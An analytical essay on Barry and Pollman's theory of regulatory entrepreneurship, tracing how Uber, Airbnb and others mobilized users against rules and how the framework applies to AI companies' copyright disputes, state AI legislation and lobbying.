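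A company that would profit from changing a law can organize the people the law hurts. It pays for the lobbyists and writes the petition, so each of them has little to do. Barry and Pollman think this is how Uber made progress against taxi rules that ordinary politics had failed to change. But the strategy depends on a company being able to profit from the change, and they concede that some problems, such as fundamental tax reform, are unlikely to attract one.

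Pollman and Barry explain the resulting coalitions with the "bootleggers and Baptists" model, which the economist Bruce Yandle described in 1983. Baptists supported limits on liquor sales because they objected to drinking, while bootleggers supported them because they made money when legal sales stopped. The Baptists made the law respectable in public, and the bootleggers supplied resources behind the scenes. The two groups didn't need to meet, because a politician could bring their support together.

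Regulatory entrepreneurs take on the politician's job of finding a sympathetic group to support their cause. Barry and Pollman call them "bootleggers who create their own Baptists." Uber's Baptists were its drivers and riders, and Airbnb's were its hosts. Tesla had more trouble finding a sympathetic group, because until shortly before 2016 its cheapest car cost $70,000. DraftKings and FanDuel could point to the many people who enjoyed their contests, but a small number of expert players took most of the winnings.

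A company can also take a successful coalition from place to place more easily than a politician can. A mayor of San Diego is unlikely to run for mayor of Los Angeles, but a business that has won in San Diego has good reason to try Los Angeles next. Barry and Pollman therefore expect regulatory entrepreneurship to have its greatest effect on state and local economic regulation.

Pollman and Barry's argument is less convincing for Airbnb. They blame restrictive zoning for high housing costs in San Francisco, where most neighborhoods limited buildings to 40 feet, and suggest that Airbnb effectively increases the supply of real estate by putting empty rooms to use. That may be true of spare bedrooms, but Kang notes complaints that landlords rented whole apartments to tourists, who paid more than permanent tenants, and that this reduced the housing available to residents and raised rents. The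 people who lose in that case are also numerous and unorganized, and no company is organizing them.

### When a popular change is a bad one

Barry and Pollman acknowledge that a company can use the same method against a good law. A rule might impose small costs on many people and give much larger benefits to a few, as when every rider pays slightly more so that wheelchair users can get a taxi. A company could organize the riders to get such a rule removed, even though it does more good than harm.

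Popular support is also a poor guide when the harm falls on people elsewhere. Pollman and Barry imagine a town, Acmeville, that considers relaxing its limits on water pollution. Voters there might support a local company that wants the change, because much of the pollution would flow downriver to other cities. Users may also misjudge their own interests, especially when they have poor information or when, as with gambling, some are vulnerable to addiction.

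A company may combine a useful reform with a harmful one. Many economists welcomed the competition Uber brought to the taxi business, but Uber also pushed for less insurance and weaker background checks than regulators wanted. A rider who signed a petition to keep Uber could not support the competition without also helping the company resist the safety rules.

A company may also seek a law that helps only itself, as Tesla did in New Jersey. The 1977 air cargo law gave existing carriers, essentially Federal Express and Flying Tiger, a year to enter new markets without competition. The group ResponsibleOhio went further. It spent more than $20 million on a failed 2015 ballot measure that would have legalized marijuana in Ohio but allowed growing only at ten sites, all of which the group owned.

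A company used to ignoring one kind of law may also ignore others. Portland, for example, fined Uber $2,000, the maximum, for violating the city's lobbying rules. Despite these concerns, Barry and Pollman remain "cautiously optimistic" that regulatory entrepreneurship could make state and local law more efficient, because users presumably support changes that benefit them.

### Public input or manipulation

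Stemler doubts that users' support is so reliable. In Stemler's account, internet platforms ask users directly for political help and, more worryingly, exploit their irrational behavior. The resulting laws strengthen the platforms' hold on the market. Stemler wants protections to stop platforms from improperly influencing consumers and, through them, lawmakers.

Kang argues that breaking the rules can give the public a say it would otherwise lack. The idea comes from *Property Outlaws*, a 2010 book by Eduardo Peñalver and Sonia Katyal, who wrote that squatters and civil rights protesters had exposed faults in property law and forced its revision. Kang admits that Uber was no underdog and had no comparable moral purpose. But if the company had obeyed the order to stop in San Francisco, few people would have tried calling a car with a phone, and the public would have had little basis for an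 opinion. People can also reject a company once they have seen it operate, as Kang says New York did with Airbnb.

This defense works best where the law is unclear, and Uber's conduct casts doubt on how unclear the law was. When Uber still used only registered limousine drivers, it lobbied local governments to prosecute Lyft and another rival, Sidecar, for using private drivers. Its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, called every Lyft trip a "criminal misdemeanor." Uber adopted the same model in 2012 and began to argue that taxi rules did not cover it. Pollman's *Corporate Disobedience* (2019), which Kang cites, notes that Uber knew many regulators considered its operations illegal.

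In May 2016, Uber and Lyft lost a referendum in Austin, Texas, on local rules that included fingerprint checks for drivers, by 56 percent to 44, and left the city. Surveys found that most residents had little trouble without them, and several smaller companies that accepted the rules took their place. Kang sees this as proof that the strategy depends on public support, but records in a footnote that Uber and Lyft later got the rules they wanted from the Texas legislature. The defeat in Austin only delayed the companies, because the state law overrode the city's through preemption, the displacement of a lower government's law by a higher government's.

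### Evidence from cities and states

Austin was part of a wider pattern. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, examined Uber's disputes in American cities, state legislatures and courts. They found that Uber first ignored the taxi rules and then largely got its way when new ones were written, which left taxis and ride-hailing companies under separate rules. They call this "challenger capture" because the newcomer had more influence over regulation than the established industry did.

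Collier and colleagues agree that Uber brought large numbers of customers and drivers into politics, but they do not think these people gained independent power. Uber acted as their substitute representative and mobilized them to support terms it found acceptable. Drivers benefited less than customers. Lawyers usually took drivers' complaints about working conditions to court on their behalf, and these complaints had not succeeded by 2018. This seriously qualifies the idea that a company can solve the problem of unorganized interests, since its users remain unorganized whenever they want something the company does not.

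In 2020 the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen wrote that an alliance with consumers could be an important source of platform companies' power. Wen, Walker and Yue came closest to measuring what such an alliance achieves in *By the People and for the People* (2025). They followed all 50 states from 2012 through 2019 and recorded each year in which ride-hailing companies asked users to sign a petition aimed at the state government. They looked at whether each state legalized ride-hailing and how many of four safety rules it adopted: higher insurance, fingerprint checks, commercial licenses and annual vehicle inspections.

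Uber did not choose at random where to start a petition, so a simple comparison of states could mislead. Wen and colleagues therefore used protests by Airbnb hosts to help predict where Uber would mobilize its users, assuming that those protests did not directly affect ride-hailing laws. In their main analysis, they controlled for the part of Uber's behavior that this prediction could not explain. They concede that laws on the two industries may be connected, and they do not claim to have proved cause and effect.

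States where the companies mobilized users were more than four times as likely to legalize ride-hailing. They also adopted over 75 percent more of the four safety rules, which the companies generally opposed. By contrast, where the companies did more conventional lobbying, measured as a one-standard-deviation higher share of the state's lobbyists, legalization was almost 50 percent more likely and safety rules were about 20 percent less strict.

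The number of petition signatures made no detectable difference, but the signature records were incomplete. Uber's petitions peaked in 2015 and then fell sharply, while its lobbying force kept growing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the company may have learned that mobilizing users could backfire. It may also have had less reason to mobilize them, since most states had passed ride-hailing laws by 2019.

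The results give some support to both Kang and Stemler, but whether the stricter rules served the public is less certain. Wen and colleagues chose the four rules because the taxi industry wanted them and ride-hailing companies opposed them. Such rules can protect passengers, but they can also protect taxis from competition. The researchers accounted for taxi companies' lobbying and protests, so the taxi industry's influence alone is less likely to explain the result.

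They also tested why the petitions might have led to tougher rules. One possibility was that companies accepted them in exchange for legalization, but the effect also appeared in rules that states passed later. The effect was stronger where elections were close and where the news media covered passenger safety more. It appeared only where users could edit their messages to lawmakers, not where they could send only the company's text.

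## How the framework applies to AI companies

### Google's self-driving cars

The original article discusses an AI business, Google's self-driving cars, which needed states to allow them on their roads. Barry and Pollman report that four states (California, Florida, Michigan and Nevada) and Washington, D.C., had agreed to tests by early 2016. Some of these jurisdictions allowed only testing, and California had published draft rules that, according to one news report, would all but outlaw Google's driverless vehicles.

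Google also lacked the allies Uber had. It had no paying passengers yet, and the public feared its driverless cars would eliminate drivers' jobs. Barry and Pollman cite a 2015 headline predicting that Uber's own driverless cars would destroy 10 million jobs by 2025.

At least some states eventually made the legal change Google wanted. Google's parent company turned the self-driving car project into a separate business, Waymo, in December 2016. By the end of 2025, Waymo was selling rides without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. California, which had considered a near-ban, had become one of its main markets.

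### How scholars have used the theory

Few scholars appear to have applied the theory to AI companies in any detail. The most direct link is Alondra Nelson's 2025 essay *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, published in the National Academy of Engineering's magazine *The Bridge*. Nelson compares AI developers with Uber and Lyft, which argued that their technology made them a new kind of service outside taxi law. AI companies likewise present their products as too new for existing law to handle. Nelson argues that companies create such gaps between law and technology on purpose. For AI developers, the disputed laws include copyright and competition law.

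Nelson cites Pollman and Barry for the idea that regulatory arbitrage is a calculated strategy, but they distinguish arbitrage from their own subject, regulatory entrepreneurship. The difference affects how a government should respond. A company that practices arbitrage needs the gap in the law to stay open, and officials can often close it by enforcing existing laws, which is the first remedy Nelson proposes. A regulatory entrepreneur wants new law in its favor and may use strict enforcement to rally its users, as Uber did in Virginia. Nelson's evidence about AI consists largely of lawsuits against developers, which show that people dispute the legality of what the companies did, but not that the companies planned to change the law.

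Several other works on AI describe arbitrage, or something close to it, without relying on Pollman and Barry's theory. *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (Solow-Niederman, 2026) examines how companies get training data. Privacy law and copyright law both govern this data, and the boundary between them is blurring. Companies exploit this blurring by buying data from other businesses, which sidesteps the privacy interests of the people the data describes, or by asking users for broad consent in their terms of service.

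Companies can also get around copyright by choosing where they copy works. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, uses Google Books as a precedent. Google scanned the books in the United States, where it could rely on fair use, a defense that permits some copying without the owner's consent. It then offered the service to readers in Europe. An AI developer could similarly train a model outside the European Union and sell access to it inside. The EU sought to prevent this through its AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. But it is unclear whether that law covers training done outside the EU.

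Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, catalog other ways around the same act. A firm might arrange its activities to fall outside the act altogether, to qualify for an exemption, or to stay out of a category that brings closer scrutiny. They call this "avoision," conduct on the line between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The catalog is intended to help regulators anticipate what firms might do, and is not a record of what firms have done.

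Yew and Judge's *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) focuses more on attempts to influence future law. It builds on 2003 work by the law professor Tim Wu, who distinguished ways of avoiding a law from ways of changing it. Yew and Judge argue that safety tests of AI models can be a way of changing the law, because the tests direct regulators toward voluntary standards that the industry controls. For example, Anthropic responded to a 2024 California safety bill by saying that the science of such tests was too young for lawmakers to be very prescriptive. A year earlier, OpenAI had urged the government to concentrate on improving the tests.

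Yew and Judge do not claim that the tests are useless or that the companies are insincere. A developer that honestly thought the science was at an early stage would have made the same statements, so they are weak evidence of a strategy. Because the California bill had not become law, Barry and Pollman would probably classify Anthropic's response as ordinary lobbying.

### Medicine, legal advice and companionship

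Some AI businesses resemble the article's cases more closely because an existing rule stands in their way. In *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reports interviews with AI startups, founders of health companies described the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval process as "a whole monster." Some tried to work in legal gray areas or exploit loopholes, and published their models' results in journals to show that the products were legitimate. One founder thought her company's AI products could save lives, but the company eventually gave them up for a more profitable but less useful business.

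These founders disliked the FDA's paperwork, and they also thought the agency's discretion gave established companies an unfair advantage. Taxi regulation provoked similar complaints. But the founders mostly described avoiding the FDA's process, which is different from campaigning to change it. A campaign is also harder for a small company because the FDA is a national agency.

AI legal services look more promising for a regulatory entrepreneur. Every state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers. The National Center for State Courts paper *Modernizing Unauthorized Practice of Law Regulations to Embrace AI-Driven Solutions* describes the differing state rules as a significant barrier to AI tools that could help people with everyday legal problems. In March 2026, headlines collected on IAALS's *Unlocking Legal Regulation* page reported that someone had sued OpenAI for practicing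 law without a license, and that New York was considering a bill to stop chatbots from giving legal or medical advice.

Barry and Pollman's argument about licensing applies well to legal services. Lawyers gain a great deal from the restriction, while the public it burdens is large and unorganized. People who cannot afford a lawyer would also make sympathetic supporters for a company that wanted to change the rules. Markovich (2026) already makes a version of the case in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, arguing that licensing rules fit software poorly and that regulators should focus on the risk of harm to consumers. The article appeared on the website of Thomson Reuters, which sells legal technology.

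The difficulty is that, according to NCSC, state bar associations and state supreme courts have traditionally led reform of these rules. Lawyers run the bar associations, and judges are less likely than a mayor to respond to thousands of emails. A company might do better with a state legislature, although the New York bill suggests that legislators could also tighten the rules.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, were on the market before most of the laws specific to them existed. Early growth gave the companies time but did not prevent legislators from acting. California's law on companion chatbots took effect on January 1, 2026. In the first weeks of that year, legislators in 27 states filed 78 bills on chatbots of various kinds, according to Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026). The law firm also counted 30 lawsuits in 2025 that accused businesses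 of using chatbots to intercept conversations illegally, up from two in 2021.

### Training on copyrighted work

Pollman and Barry wrote before ChatGPT existed, so applying their tests to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic requires inference. Copyright is the strongest candidate for an issue that fits their framework. These developers trained their models on enormous amounts of text, much of it copyrighted, without asking the owners. This put the legality of a main part of their operations in doubt, which is one of the kinds of legal problem Pollman and Barry describe.

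It is less clear that the companies planned to change the law. They argue that existing law already permits training because training is fair use. According to *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, an article in the *Houston Law Review*, the practice began with university researchers, who found that larger and more varied datasets produced better models. Developers may have continued the practice without thinking much about the law. Still, Barry and Pollman counted Sony's victory in the lawsuit over its video recorder as a success for regulatory entrepreneurship, even though Sony was also arguing about what existing law meant.

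Copyright is also national law decided by federal judges, and Napster and Aereo both failed in those courts. AI companies have done better there than that history would suggest. However, in February 2025 the judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* rejected the fair use defense of Ross, a startup that had used Thomson Reuters's material to build a competing legal research tool. Ross had already closed in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

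That June, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a different judge ruled that training on books could be fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence that its models hurt sales of their books. The judge added that training without permission would be illegal in many other circumstances.

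In October 2025, a judge refused to dismiss claims in *Authors Guild v. OpenAI*. The law professor Matthew Sag suggested the ruling might affect even Wikipedia. In December, OpenAI announced a partnership with Disney. Such deals can turn a possible opponent into an ally, much as Flying Tiger's change of sides helped Federal Express. But Sag does not think licensing can solve the training data problem, so developers probably still need courts to accept fair use.

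These results support part of the theory. Anthropic's popularity did not protect it from private copyright owners, but its growth allowed it to raise enough money to pay a $1.5 billion settlement, which would have destroyed a company like Ross. It seems that a large AI developer can now treat even a settlement of that size as a business expense.

The strength of a company's legal argument also matters. Google Books and Sony both won under national copyright law by arguing fair use, the defense AI developers rely on. Napster and Aereo may have lost because their legal arguments were weaker, not only because they were fighting in federal court.

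### Laws that have not yet passed

Most of the industry's political work concerns laws that do not exist yet. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *Mapping AI Policy* that state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and enacted almost 150. A company that opposes such a bill is usually protecting a business that is already legal, and Barry and Pollman treat that as conventional lobbying.

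OpenAI's campaign in the states is harder to classify because the company has supported some new laws. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, previously ran policy at Airbnb, where he promised after the Proposition F victory that the company would "spend what it takes to succeed." In the spring of 2026, Lehane told Politico that because Congress was deadlocked, OpenAI would pursue "reverse federalism" by persuading several large states to pass similar safety laws, which together would work as a national standard (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*).

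California and New York had passed such laws in late 2025, after substantial input from OpenAI's lobbyists. The laws require developers of advanced AI to publish and report certain information, but they create little new liability for serious harm. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a safety group, told Politico that OpenAI had worked to weaken both. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, partly at OpenAI's urging. Lancieri and colleagues write that technology companies had warned him about losing the race to develop AI. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any one group had engineered his decisions.

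In Illinois, however, OpenAI endorsed a bill that also required outside audits. Calvin had expected the company to oppose audits and was pleasantly surprised. Anthropic backed a competing bill, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*.

Lehane argued for accepting relatively strong rules on the grounds that regulation gives the public confidence in the technology. This sounds like Pollman's idea of social license. A company may also benefit from supporting rules it can easily meet. *For AI, the Worm Has Turned*, a newsletter from the investment firm Tusk Ventures, advises AI founders to use public hostility to propose standards that their own product meets, and ideally only their own. Tesla's law in New Jersey had that effect, although Tesla had first needed the law to sell its cars there.

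Technology lobbyists also spent nearly a year pressing Congress to block state AI laws, warning of a patchwork of conflicting rules. Gizmodo reported that attempts to pass a ten-year moratorium had repeatedly failed. Uber and Lyft also went to a higher level of government when they got the Texas legislature to override Austin, but Congress is harder to move than a state legislature. Barry and Pollman predicted in 2016 that gridlock in Washington would leave more for the states to decide, and Lehane's strategy starts from that assumption.

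Companies and their executives pay for election campaigns too. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund, spent well over $1 million against a congressional candidate who had been the lead sponsor of New York's AI law. Politico reported that other committees backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races. These efforts are much larger than Tesla's in Texas, but they use equally conventional methods.

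### A billion users and the neighbors of data centers

More than a billion people use AI, far more than Uber or Airbnb could mobilize in 2015. Barry and Pollman expected advances in computing to help companies learn more about their users and find new ways to mobilize them. A chatbot seems well suited to mobilizing users, since many people use one every day and could read a political appeal there.

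Politico and Gizmodo, however, describe a campaign that works through governors, lobbyists and political committees. Neither mentions an appeal to ChatGPT's users like the ones Uber sent its riders. Some developer may have made one, but the reported campaign contrasts with Lehane's work at Airbnb, where hosts and guests knocked on doors.

AI users might be harder to organize, because someone who loses one chatbot can usually switch to another, whereas an Uber driver or Airbnb host could lose an income. A bill that requires developers to report safety incidents also does not threaten to take anything away from users. Uber could tell New Yorkers that they would wait 25 minutes for a car. OpenAI would have more trouble making a reporting requirement feel like a personal loss, though a ban on chatbots giving legal or medical advice might feel like one.

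AI companies face organized opposition where they want to build. Some local governments have adopted moratoria or other limits on data centers, and residents often object to higher utility bills and heavy water use.

Uber's riders lived in the cities whose rules it wanted to change, but a data center serves people all over the world. Its noise, power lines and water use affect the people nearby, who elect the local officials. Even if a developer persuaded millions of its users to sign a petition, a county official would have little reason to listen, because hardly any of them could vote there.
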